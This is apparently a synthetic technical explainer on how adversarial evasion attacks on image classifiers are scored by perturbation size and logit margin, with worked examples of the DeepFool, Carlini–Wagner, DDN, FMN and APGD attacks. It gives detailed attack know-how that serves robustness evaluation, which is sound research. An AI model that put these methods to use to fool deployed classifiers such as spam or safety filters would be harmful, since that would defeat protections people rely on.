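# Scoring adversarial attacks by perturbation size and decision margin

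## Perturbation size and decision margin

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail. In an adversarial attack, someone alters an input to make the classifier get it wrong, usually by a change too small for a person to notice or care about. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), categorizes this as evasion, an attack on a trained model, in contrast to poisoning, which corrupts the training. Adversarial attacks are older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces them to 2004 work on spam filters, in which a few well-chosen word changes got a message past a linear classifier and left the message readable. Deep networks also proved easy to fool, and *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compares 20 attacks in 102 implementations.

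Two scores are common for ranking adversarial attacks. The first is the size of the perturbation, with smaller being better. The second limits the perturbation's size and measures how far the highest-scoring wrong class leads the correct class after the attack.

A neural network classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and outputs the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. People read these numbers as the model's confidence in each class. With two classes and logits of 2.5 and 0, the confidence in the first class is 92%. With logits of 25 and 0, it is above 99.999999%. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest logit.

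An input is a list of numbers. For an image, these are the brightness of each pixel in each colour, on a scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation is the list of changes to those numbers, and it has four standard measures of size. For the perturbation (0.3, −0.4), the ℓ0 norm, or number of changed values, is 2. (ℓ0 is not strictly a norm, since doubling every change leaves the count the same, but it is still called one.) The ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, is 0.7. The ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length, is 0.5, and the ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute change, is 0.4. These measures can differ widely on large inputs. Images in CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small colour photographs, have 3,072 values each, and researchers often cap the ℓ∞ norm at 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale. A perturbation that changes every value by that much has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74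 and an ℓ1 norm of about 96.

Most of this literature assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the model completely. NIST concedes that this assumption is very strong and justifies it as a test against the worst case. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, add the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. In practice, white-box access gives the attacker gradients. The gradient of a logit with respect to the input has one entry per input value, and each entry is the rate at which the logit rises as that value rises. According to *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the boundary is close in a few directions and further away in most. Random noise tends to miss the close directions, and gradients help an attacker find them.

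### Two quantities called margin

The logit margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. With y for the true class and f for the logits,

m(x) = f_y(x) − max f_j(x), over all classes j other than y.

The decision margin is positive when the classifier is right, negative when it is wrong and zero on the boundary. Reversing the sign gives the wrong-class margin, the lead of the best wrong class over the true one. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) treats the wrong-class margin as a loss and points out that it is unbounded in the correct direction. It is also unbounded in the incorrect direction.

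The distance to the boundary is the norm of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier err on the input. Unlike the logit margin, which has no natural unit, this distance is measured in the input's units, such as pixel brightness.

Papers use "margin" for both the distance in input space and the quantity at the output. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) uses "margin" for the distance, and the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) calls it the "decision margin", while *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) means the quantity at the output. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) defines the two separately, as input margin and class margin. It is safest to use "margin" only for logits and "distance" only for inputs.

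### A linear example

Suppose a classifier has two classes, and the true class's logit exceeds the other's by 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3. At the input x = (0.5, 1), the logit margin is 1.5 + 4 − 3 = 2.5. The decision boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 3.

A perturbation (a, b) changes the margin by 3a + 4b. The attacker needs the smallest perturbation that brings this sum to −2.5, and the norm determines how size is measured. Under ℓ2, the smallest perturbation is perpendicular to the line. Each unit of length reduces the margin by √(9 + 16) = 5, so the distance is 2.5/5 = 0.5. Under ℓ∞, only the largest change counts, so the attacker changes both values by the full amount. Each unit then reduces the margin by 3 + 4 = 7, and the distance is 2.5/7, about 0.36. Under ℓ1, size is the sum of the absolute changes, so the attacker changes only the value with the larger weight.

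| Perturbation norm | Fall in margin per unit | Distance to the boundary | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 4 | 0.625 | (0, −0.625) |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 0.5 | (−0.3, −0.4) |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | about 0.36 | (−0.36, −0.36) |

The second column holds the dual norm of the weights. For a perturbation in ℓp, the dual norm is ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so that ℓ2 pairs with itself and ℓ1 with ℓ∞. Hölder's inequality caps the change in margin at the perturbation's ℓp norm times the weights' ℓq norm, and the best-aimed perturbation reaches the cap. Hence

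distance = margin / dual norm of the weights.

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, write out the three cases in the table, and *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) states the result for every p ≥ 1. The formula does not cover ℓ0. The ℓ0 distance here is 1, because changing the second value alone is enough.

If the attacker uses an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.6 in the same direction, slightly larger than necessary, the input moves to (0.14, 0.52) and the margin falls to 2.5 − 5 × 0.6 = −0.5. The wrong class then leads by 0.5, with a softmax confidence of 62%.

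Multiplying all the logits by ten changes the weights to (30, 40) and the margin of the original input to 25. The dual norm also grows tenfold, so the ℓ2 distance is still 25/50 = 0.5. The boundary has not moved, and the classifier makes the same decision on every input. But the same perturbation of 0.6 now yields a wrong-class margin of 5 and a softmax confidence of 99.3%. A larger wrong-class margin against one model than against another is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the first model is easier to attack.

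With more than two classes, each wrong class has its own boundary with the true class, and the nearest boundary may not be the runner-up's. Suppose class B trails the true class by 2 logits, and the difference between their weight vectors has dual norm 2. Class C trails by 3 logits, with a dual norm of 6. Dividing each logit gap by its dual norm gives the distance to the boundary, which is 1 for B and 0.5 for C, so C's boundary is nearer even though B is the runner-up. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) therefore computes this ratio for every wrong class and takes the smallest.

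### Why the formula is approximate for a network

In a neural network the gradient of the logit margin takes the place of the weights:

distance ≈ m(x) / dual norm of the gradient of m at x.

This estimate would be exact if the margin kept falling at the same rate all the way to the boundary, but the gradient gives the slope only at x. For example, suppose the input is a single value between 0 and 1 and the margin is 1 − 4x². At x = 0.25, the margin is 0.75 and the slope has size 2, so the estimated distance is 0.375. The true boundary is at x = 0.5, only 0.25 away. Where the slope flattens instead of steepening, the estimate is too small. Sridhar (2026) notes in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* that, by Taylor's theorem, the error of the linear approximation on a smooth classifier grows at most with the square of the perturbation. The formula therefore works best for inputs already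 close to the boundary.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues partly address this by iterating. Their attack takes the step given by the linear formula, recomputes the gradients at the new point, and repeats until the label changes, with an extra 2% to cross the boundary. On the curved example above, it would stop after one step with a perturbation 50% longer than necessary. The researchers acknowledge that the method is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the minimum, though the perturbations they found in practice were very small.

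A related formula gives a guarantee. If the margin changes by at most L per unit of ℓ2 distance everywhere (L is then a Lipschitz constant), no perturbation smaller than m(x)/L can flip the decision, as *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* restates. The guarantee is conservative. In the example, the steepest slope between 0 and 1 is 8, so the guaranteed radius is 0.75/8, or about 0.09, while the true distance is 0.25. For deep networks, computing either the exact distance or the exact L is impractical, according to Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*.

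The same researchers measured how well the logit margin stands in for the distance, using 32 models trained to resist attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They estimated each test image's ℓ∞ distance with an attack, then compared the ranking of images by distance with the ranking by logit margin. The Kendall rank correlation, where 1 means identical order, ranged from 0.28 to 0.85. This means that the two quantities agree on which of two random images is safer about 64% of the time for the worst model and about 92% for the best. Thirty of the 32 models scored 0.68 or more. The other two were trained with methods that deliberately push the boundary away from the training images, which suggests that a model can gain distance without a matching gain in logit margin. The correlation is computed over images within one model and ignores the scale of the logits, so it does not help with comparisons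 between models.

### One problem with two objectives

Cinà and colleagues write the attacker's task as a single problem with two things to minimise at once:

minimise ( L(x + δ, y), ‖δ‖ ), keeping every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

Here δ is the perturbation, ‖δ‖ is its norm, and L is a misclassification loss, which is high while the classifier is right and falls as it goes wrong. The simplest choice for L is the logit margin. Keeping ‖δ‖ small conflicts with making L low, because a lower L requires a larger perturbation. In the linear example, the lowest margin reachable at ℓ2 size r is 2.5 − 5r, so the best trade-offs form a line.

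To get one answer from two objectives, the attacker fixes one and optimises the other. A minimum-norm attack fixes the outcome, which can be any error, and minimises the norm; in the example, the smallest norm is 0.5. A fixed-budget attack fixes the largest permitted norm, the perturbation budget ε, and minimises the loss; for ε = 0.6, it reaches a margin of −0.5. Biggio and Roli call the version that maximises the wrong-class margin a maximum-confidence attack. Carlini and colleagues list two common definitions of a model's robustness that match the two families: the average smallest distance and the average worst loss within a perturbation budget. Researchers disagree about which family an evaluation should use.

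If both searches were perfect, they would always agree on whether an attack succeeds, because an error exists within the perturbation budget ε exactly when the distance to the nearest error is at most ε. But even for a linear classifier, the nearest error and the worst error within the budget can be different. Suppose that, in addition to classes B and C, there is a class D that trails the true class by 6 logits with a dual norm of 10, which puts it at distance 0.6. The minimum-norm attack ends in C, at distance 0.5. A maximum-confidence attack with ε = 1 ends in D, which then leads the true class by 10 − 6 = 4 logits, whereas C could lead by at most 6 − 3 = 3.

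### Robust accuracy and the robustness curve

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right after an attack with a given perturbation budget ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines ideal robust accuracy as the fraction of inputs whose distance to the decision boundary exceeds ε. An input that the classifier gets wrong before any attack has distance 0, so robust accuracy at ε = 0 equals ordinary accuracy. Plotting robust accuracy against ε gives the robustness curve.

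A list of distances, one per input, therefore fixes the whole curve. Suppose five inputs have distances 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. Robust accuracy starts at 80%, then drops to 60% when ε reaches 0.2, to 20% at 0.5 and to 0% at 0.9. The usual summaries can be read from this curve. The median distance, 0.5, is where it crosses 50%, and the mean distance, 0.42, is the area under it. Cinà and colleagues use this area as the basis of their optimality score for attacks. The curve does not show the wrong-class margin, because an input counts as lost at ε whether the wrong class leads slightly or by 50 logits.

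Robust accuracy at one ε is a single point on the curve of robust accuracy against ε, and models may rank differently at another point. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked two CIFAR-10 models, one trained on attacked images and one trained with a robust loss. The first model had higher robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ perturbation budget of 1/255 (62% versus 57%) but lower robust accuracy at 8/255 (8% versus 27%).

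The choice of norm also matters, though this is less apparent with linear models. Göpfert and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier, switching norms only stretches or compresses the curve along the ε axis, because the distances in the different norms stand in fixed ratios (0.625 to 0.5 to 0.36 in the example above). When the boundary is curved, these ratios can vary from point to point. In their example, points lie around a parabola, all at ℓ2 distance 1 from it but at varying ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances. The ℓ2 curve jumps at a single value of ε, while the curves for the other two norms change in several steps.

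The distances discussed so far are true distances, which an attack can only estimate. As Scionis and colleagues note, the estimate is an upper bound, because a smaller adversarial perturbation than the one the attack found may exist. The measured curve can therefore lie above the true one but never below it, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks also differ in how much computation the curve requires. Carlini and colleagues explain that after one run of a minimum-norm attack, the evaluator sorts the results by distance and sweeps a threshold across them. A fixed-budget attack needs a new run for every value of ε, or a binary search over ε for each input.

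## The case for scoring by the smallest perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define a classifier's robustness at an input as the input's distance to the decision boundary. For the classifier as a whole, they divide each distance by the ℓ2 length of the input and average over inputs. The distance depends on the model, the input and a norm, but not on a loss function or the scale of the logits, which is a large part of its appeal.

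In the linear example, the distance stayed the same when the logits grew tenfold. In trained networks, too, the distance can change much less than the logits. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, trained networks with defensive distillation, a proposed defence that made the logits about 80 times larger. The average ℓ2 distance they found rose by 25% on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and by 82% on CIFAR-10.

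Scoring by distance also spares the evaluator from choosing a perturbation budget, ε, which can decide how models rank. When Scionis and colleagues moved ε away from the values used by RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models shifted by at least five places under ℓ2. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) prefer minimum-norm attacks because one run covers every ε. The evaluator must still choose a norm. Carlini and Wagner built attacks for three norms and declined to say which was best, since none matches human perception perfectly. Some security researchers also object that a real attacker has no reason to stop at the decision boundary.

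The score's main limit is that an attack finds only an upper bound on the true distance. Proving a lower bound is possible in principle but much harder. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) calculated how much each of the eight layers of AlexNet, an early image network, can amplify a change. The product of their eight figures is almost 800,000. With a Lipschitz constant that large, even a logit margin of 10 guarantees an ℓ2 distance of only about 0.00001.

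Weak attacks can rank models incorrectly because they overestimate some models' distances more than others'. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network on examples from the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of equal size in every pixel. They then tracked the network's robustness with that method and with their own, more accurate attack. The fast gradient sign method exaggerated the effect of the retraining and missed a loss of robustness after the first round.

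The upper bound is also useful outside security. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimate how much of the input space lies close to a network's boundary, using a fast attack to bound each sampled point's distance from it. The attack can fail here too, and it became much less effective in networks that had trained for too long, where many gradients far from the boundary were zero.

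### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy and colleagues were studying how stable neural networks are, and they made what the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) calls the first attack on deep image classifiers. They wanted to test a common assumption, namely that a network which classifies an image correctly will do the same for every very similar image. For an image x and a target class l, they look for the nearest image that the network assigns to l:

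minimise ‖r‖₂ such that the network assigns x + r to class l, keeping every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

The condition on the class is the difficult part. It either holds or fails, so it gives the search no gradient to follow. The researchers replace it with a loss that falls as the network's confidence in class l rises:

minimise c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), keeping every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

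They solve this with a box-constrained version of L-BFGS, which keeps the pixel values in range. L-BFGS is a standard optimisation algorithm that uses recent gradients to estimate how the slope is changing. The weight c controls how heavily the formula penalises large perturbations. If c is too high, the perturbation is too small to change the label, and if c is too low, the perturbation is larger than necessary, so the researchers repeat the optimisation for different values of c. They write that they look for the minimum c that works, but since c multiplies the perturbation size in their formula, the smallest perturbation comes from the largest c that still changes the label. This procedure would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, but neural network losses are not, so it gives an approximation.

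The attack succeeded on every image tested. One MNIST network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, fell to 0% accuracy under an average distortion of 0.058 (the root mean square change per pixel). The same network made no errors on images with random noise of size 0.1. A linear classifier with a very strong penalty on large weights was less accurate than the network but harder to fool. Its test error was 20%, against 1.6% for the network, and fooling it took an average distortion of 0.14.

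The method was slow, taking more than 4 seconds per image on a small MNIST network and more than 50 seconds on a larger CIFAR-10 network when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured it. According to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), its slowness made training networks on adversarial examples impractical at the time.

### DeepFool

DeepFool, the attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, has no weight to tune. It repeats the linear step from the previous section. With m for the logit margin at the current point and g for its gradient, each step under ℓ2 is

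r = −m·g / ‖g‖₂².

For ℓ∞, the attack changes every pixel by the same amount, m divided by the ℓ1 norm of the gradient.

Suppose the input is a single value x and the margin is x² − 0.16, so the boundary is at 0.4. Starting from x = 0.8, the margin is 0.48 and the slope is 1.6, so the first step has length 0.3 and leads to 0.5. The next two steps lead to 0.41 and 0.4001. The steps keep getting closer to the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool increases the total perturbation by 2% at the end to cross it. The resulting perturbation is 0.408, compared with a true distance of 0.4.

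Inputs with many values introduce another source of error. Each step takes the shortest way to the boundary from the current point, and nothing in the procedure pulls the result back towards the original image. If the gradient changes direction along the way, the attack can reach a part of the boundary that is not the nearest to the original.

DeepFool's step, like the distance, does not change when the logits are rescaled, but only if the attack uses the logits directly. Carlini and Wagner explain that DeepFool and L-BFGS fail on distilled networks when they use the softmax outputs, because the gradients are so small that they round to zero. The scale of the logits can therefore affect whether an attack finds the distance.

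DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. It took 0.11 seconds on the small MNIST network and 1.1 seconds on the larger CIFAR-10 network. Its perturbations were slightly smaller than those of L-BFGS. On the MNIST network they were 20% of the image's length, compared with 25% for L-BFGS, and on the CIFAR-10 network they were 2.3%, compared with 2.4%.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the penalty approach and improved its parts. For a target class t, their loss is

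h(x′) = max( max f_j(x′) − f_t(x′), 0 ), where the inner maximum is over all classes j other than t.

The loss is the amount by which the target class's logit falls below the highest other logit. It reaches zero once the two are equal, and from then on the attack only shrinks the perturbation. The published version adds a confidence parameter κ, which makes the attack continue until the target's logit exceeds the highest other logit by κ. Setting κ to 0 gives the smallest perturbations. Cross-entropy, the usual loss until then, did worse in the paper's tests. Its gradient is tiny near the original image and grows exponentially on the way to the boundary, so no single weight c suits the whole path.

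The pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 1. Simply clipping them inside the loss can trap the search, because a pixel that has gone far past 1 has a gradient of zero, and the optimiser cannot tell that it should come back. Carlini and Wagner instead write each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and search over w. The function tanh only takes values between −1 and 1, so every w gives a valid pixel, and the researchers can use Adam, a fast optimiser that does not handle constraints. The full problem for ℓ2 is

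minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·h(x + δ).

Here c multiplies the loss instead of the perturbation size, the reverse of Szegedy and colleagues' formula, so the attack needs the smallest c that works. It can start from several random points near the image to avoid poor local minima.

Image files store only 256 brightness levels, and rounding to the nearest level can undo an attack this close to the boundary. Carlini and Wagner round the image and, if the attack then fails, adjust one pixel at a time until it works again.

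The other two norms need different procedures. The ℓ0 norm has no useful gradient, so the attack runs the ℓ2 version, freezes the pixel that contributed least, and repeats until it fails. The ℓ∞ norm penalises only the largest change. When two pixels have almost equal changes, gradient descent reduces one while the other grows, then switches. The attack avoids this by penalising every change above a threshold, which it lowers by 10% after each successful round.

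### Why the penalty weight needs a search

The linear example from the previous section shows what c does. The margin there was 2.5 and fell by 5 per unit of ℓ2 distance, so the true distance was 0.5. Along the best direction, the attack has to

minimise δ² + c·max(2.5 − 5δ, 0).

Before the boundary, the slope of this expression is 2δ − 5c, which is zero at δ = 2.5c. With c = 0.1, the minimum is at δ = 0.25, so the attack stops halfway to the boundary, with a margin of 1.25 left, and fails. At c = 0.2, the minimum reaches the boundary at δ = 0.5. With any larger c it stays there, because beyond the boundary the penalty is zero and the remaining term, δ², increases with δ.

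A very large c would always work for an exact minimiser in this example, but gradient descent takes steps of finite size and can overshoot. With c = 10 and a step of 0.01 times the slope, a search at δ = 0.49 moves next to 0.98, almost twice the necessary distance, and needs 34 more steps to get back below 0.5. A large c does more harm in a network with many inputs. Carlini and Wagner found that the first steps then follow whatever direction reduces the loss fastest, distance has little influence, and the search settles on a worse solution. In their MNIST test, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but found larger perturbations.

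The right c also differs between inputs and between models. An input twice as far from the same boundary, with a margin of 5, needs a c of at least 0.4. If all the logits are ten times larger, the threshold in the original example falls from 0.2 to 0.02, so an attacker who keeps the old c is using ten times the value needed.

Carlini and Wagner therefore run a binary search for each image, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. In 70% of cases, the smallest successful c gave a distance within 5% of the best for any c, and in 98% it was within 30%. Each value of c tried requires a complete optimisation. Their comparison of loss functions used 20 values with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 steps per attack. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, so an attack uses 400,000 queries if each pass counts as one. Cinà and colleagues allow 2,000 queries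 per image in their benchmark, so they had to shorten the search. The software library adversarial-attacks-pytorch uses one fixed c instead of searching, with a warning in its documentation that too low a value seldom produces adversarial images.

### Mean, median and per-input distances

Evaluators usually summarize the distances for all inputs in a single number. Suppose model A has a distance of 0.5 on all five test images, and model B has distances of 0.05, 0.05, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.4. Both models have a mean and median distance of 0.5. But at a perturbation budget of 0.1, A has a robust accuracy of 100% and B has 60%. At a budget of 1, A has 0% and B has 20%.

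Failed attacks distort the mean further. If the attack fails on B's last image and the evaluator averages only the successes, the mean drops from 0.5 to 0.275, even though the attack has become worse. Carlini and Wagner's tables also average only over successes. Against the hardest target class for each MNIST image, attacks using their logit loss always succeeded, with a mean distance of 6.03. The same loss computed on softmax outputs had a mean distance of 2.93 but succeeded on only 18% of the images, so it would look twice as good if the success rate were left out.

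The median handles failed attacks better. Pintor and colleagues count a failure as an infinite distance, which leaves B's median at 0.5. The median stays finite as long as the attack fails on fewer than half of the images. Cinà and colleagues criticise the median for hiding these failures, since an attack that fails on 40% of the images can have the same median as one that never fails. With no limit on the perturbation, an attack should always succeed, so a failure suggests a fault in the attack or its settings. One library's version of DeepFool succeeded on only 85% of CIFAR-10 images.

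Pintor and colleagues assign a distance of 0 to images that the model gets wrong without any attack, so their mean distance mixes ordinary accuracy with robustness. For example, if a model is 80% accurate and has a mean distance of 0.5 on the images it gets right, its overall mean is 0.4. Carlini and Wagner left such images out of their test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

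The full list of distances avoids most of these problems. It determines the robustness curve and also identifies which images are vulnerable, which the curve does not. Evaluators can compare two attacks image by image and keep the smaller distance for each, which tightens the upper bound on the true distance. But they still can't tell from the list how far each recorded distance is above the true one.

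### The early figures and how they aged

The original papers reported distortion in different units, so their numbers are hard to compare even when all the networks were trained on ImageNet. Szegedy and colleagues reported an average root mean square change per pixel of 0.0065 for AlexNet. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported 0.0019 for GoogLeNet, as a fraction of the image's ℓ2 norm. Carlini and Wagner reported an average ℓ2 distortion of 0.32 for Inception v3. They also warn against comparing distortion across datasets. Their ℓ0 attack has to change about ten times as many pixels on ImageNet as on MNIST, but ImageNet images have 114 times as many pixels, so the share that changes is much smaller.

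Comparisons on the same network are more useful, and they show how loose the early bounds were. Carlini and Wagner ran their attack and DeepFool on the same networks and found smaller perturbations than DeepFool did, although Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had believed a year earlier that DeepFool's were close to the minimum. The average ℓ2 distance for Carlini and Wagner's attack was 1.36 on MNIST, 0.17 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 on ImageNet, compared with 2.11, 0.85 and 0.91 for DeepFool. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool had made the model look five times as robust as the newer attack did. Carlini and Wagner's attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ℓ2 attacks.

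Their attack has since been overtaken in turn. Pintor and colleagues compared it with their own minimum-norm attack, FMN, at about 1,000 queries per run and with settings tuned for each image. These are the median ℓ2 distances for three MNIST networks:

| Network | Carlini–Wagner | FMN |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.49 | 1.41 |
| Trained against ℓ2 attacks | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| Trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 4.22 | 1.23 |

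The two attacks roughly agree on the first two networks. On the third, the Carlini–Wagner distance is more than three times too large, so that network looks the most robust under Carlini–Wagner but the least robust under the other attack. A longer search might have narrowed the gap, but an evaluator with only the older attack and this amount of computing would have picked the wrong network.

In the benchmark of Cinà and colleagues, two versions of DeepFool are among the five worst ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10. They score 41% and 32% for optimality, where 100% means that an attack matched, on every image, the smallest perturbation any tested attack found. The best attack scores 93%. The seven minimum-norm attacks that Scionis and colleagues pooled in 2026 do not include L-BFGS, DeepFool or Carlini–Wagner. Two of the seven, FMN and a variant of projected gradient descent, still use DeepFool's linear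 estimate of the distance to the decision boundary to choose how large a perturbation to try first.

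## Attacks that adapt the budget or follow the boundary

The Carlini–Wagner attack uses most of its queries to search for the penalty weight c, and a value that suits one image may not suit the next. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, by Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, recorded the best c for each image in a set of MNIST attacks. The values ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, and attacks on networks trained to resist them often required the higher values.

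An attack can easily enforce a size limit by projection, which moves the perturbation back to the nearest point inside the limit whenever a step takes it outside. It cannot enforce an error this way because the attacker doesn't know where the nearest error is, which is why the penalty is needed. Rony and colleagues therefore consider the fixed-budget problem easier. Several later minimum-norm attacks take advantage of this by running a fixed-budget attack whose perturbation budget changes at every step. Others follow the decision boundary or adjust c during a single run.

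### DDN: direction from the gradient, length from the outcome

The attack of Rony and colleagues is called DDN, for "decoupled direction and norm". It keeps a radius ε, which starts at 1. At each iteration it takes a step of length s along the gradient g of the cross-entropy loss, then rescales the whole perturbation to length ε:

δ ← δ + s·g / ‖g‖₂, then δ ← ε·δ / ‖δ‖₂.

Each update to the radius ε depends only on whether the current image fools the classifier. If it does, ε is multiplied by 1 − γ, and if it doesn't, ε is multiplied by 1 + γ. The attack doesn't penalize the norm, so there is no c to search for. It divides the gradient by its length so that the steep growth of the cross-entropy gradient doesn't affect the step length.

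The researchers set γ to 0.05 so that the attack could find the smallest possible change to an 8-bit image, which moves one value by 1/255. A hundred consecutive reductions of 5% shrink the radius from 1 to about 1.5/255, just small enough to find such a change after rounding. Once the direction has settled, the radius goes up and down across the boundary. One increase and one decrease together multiply it by 1 − γ², or 0.9975, so the radius still shrinks slowly.

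On MNIST, 100 iterations of DDN gave an average ℓ2 distance of 1.46. The Carlini–Wagner attack reached 1.40 but needed about 54,000 gradient computations per batch. On 1,000 ImageNet images, 300 iterations of DDN took half an hour and gave an average of 0.37, compared with 35 hours and 0.47 for Carlini–Wagner. DDN was fast enough to use during training. Rony and colleagues trained the network on the closest adversarial example they found for each image, with the perturbation limited to a maximum norm, instead of the worst example within a fixed radius.

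### FMN: a margin attack inside a moving ball

FMN, the fast minimum-norm attack of Pintor and colleagues, keeps DDN's rule of shrinking the budget ε when the current input is misclassified and growing it otherwise. It replaces the cross-entropy with the logit margin m and works in all four norms. DDN always puts the perturbation on the surface of the ball of radius ε, which Pintor and colleagues say hinders the search in norms other than ℓ2, especially the sparse ones. FMN only requires the perturbation to stay inside the ball.

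Each iteration begins by setting the radius:

- If the attack has not found any error yet, ε = ‖δ‖ + m / dual norm of the gradient of m. This is the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary.
- If it has found an error before but the current image is classified correctly, ε ← (1 + γ)·ε.
- If the current image is an error, ε ← (1 − γ)·ε, or the smallest successful norm so far if that is lower.

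The attack then takes a step that lowers the logit margin, projects the perturbation back into the ball and clips the pixels to their valid range. For ℓ0, the projection keeps the ε largest changes and sets the rest to zero. The factor γ falls along a cosine curve during the run, so the swings around the boundary get smaller.

The curved example from the first section shows the radius at work. The input is a single value, 0.25, the margin is 1 − 4x², and the true distance to the boundary is 0.25. Suppose the run has eight iterations, γ falls from 0.3 to 0, and every step is long enough to reach the edge of the ball. These are the first six iterations:

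| Iteration | How the radius changes | Radius ε | Margin at the edge | Outcome | Best distance so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | linear estimate, 0.75/2 | 0.375 | −0.56 | error | 0.375 |
| 2 | shrinks by 25.6% | 0.279 | −0.12 | error | 0.279 |
| 3 | shrinks by 20.7% | 0.221 | 0.11 | correct | 0.279 |
| 4 | grows by 15% | 0.254 | −0.02 | error | 0.254 |
| 5 | shrinks by 9.3% | 0.231 | 0.08 | correct | 0.254 |
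| 6 | grows by 4.4% | 0.241 | 0.04 | correct | 0.254 |

DeepFool would have stopped after the first iteration. FMN ends within 2% of the true distance, and a real run has hundreds of iterations to refine the result.

Apart from the moving radius, every iteration of FMN is a step of a maximum-confidence attack. It finds the smallest perturbation by repeatedly trying to make the wrong-class margin as large as possible. The nearest error and the worst error within a perturbation budget can differ, but they become the same when the radius shrinks to the true distance. In the earlier example with several classes, class C lay at distance 0.5 and class D at 0.6, and D gave the larger wrong-class margin at ε = 1. Below ε = 0.75, C gives the larger margin, and below 0.6, the ball no longer reaches D. A gradient attack can still move toward D for too long and fail to find C, so the result remains an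 upper bound on the true distance.

Minimum-norm attacks such as FMN can also be used at a fixed budget. Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard fixed-budget attack, at fixed perturbation budgets on two ImageNet networks. FMN had a higher success rate in five of six comparisons and tied in the sixth. For example, with an ℓ1 budget of 1 on ResNet-18, FMN succeeded on 38% of images and PGD on 31%.

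FMN did less well than DDN on an MNIST network trained with certified bounds, with a median ℓ2 distance of 0.94 compared with 0.79. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images hindered FMN's first steps. Flat regions are especially a problem for the linear estimate, because dividing by a gradient close to zero gives a huge radius.

### A minimum-norm version of APGD

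A simpler way to get distances from a fixed-budget attack is to run it several times in a binary search over ε. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) did this with APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. The search covered 0 to 32/255 for each image, so the first run used 16/255 and later runs halved the remaining interval. On 128 CIFAR-10 images, five runs took about 18 seconds and gave a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.054. A single run of the paper's version of FMN took about 5 seconds and gave 0.053.

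Scionis and colleagues instead build the search into APGD. Their minimum-norm version, APGD_min, takes its first radius from the linear estimate. As in FMN, the radius then moves towards the smallest successful norm when the model misclassifies the example, and grows when it doesn't. These changes get smaller over the run. The step size scales with the radius, because a step that suits a large ball is too long for a small one. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step size and restarts from the best adversarial example so far.

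For ℓ2 and ℓ∞, these are the only changes to APGD. The ℓ1 version also keeps APGD's ℓ1-specific features, including steps that change only some of the pixels and an exact projection onto the part of the ball where all pixel values are valid. Projecting onto the ball first and then clipping can give a different point. The researchers' largest attack ensembles for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ use more than half of their queries on APGD_min.

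### The Brendel–Bethge attack: starting from the wrong side

The attacks described so far start at the original image, where the gradient may be nearly zero or point in a useless direction. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues start from an image that the classifier assigns to another class, which in their experiments is the closest such image in the dataset. A binary search of at most ten steps between this image and the original finds a point near the boundary. The attack then follows the boundary towards the original, staying where the researchers expect gradients to be most reliable.

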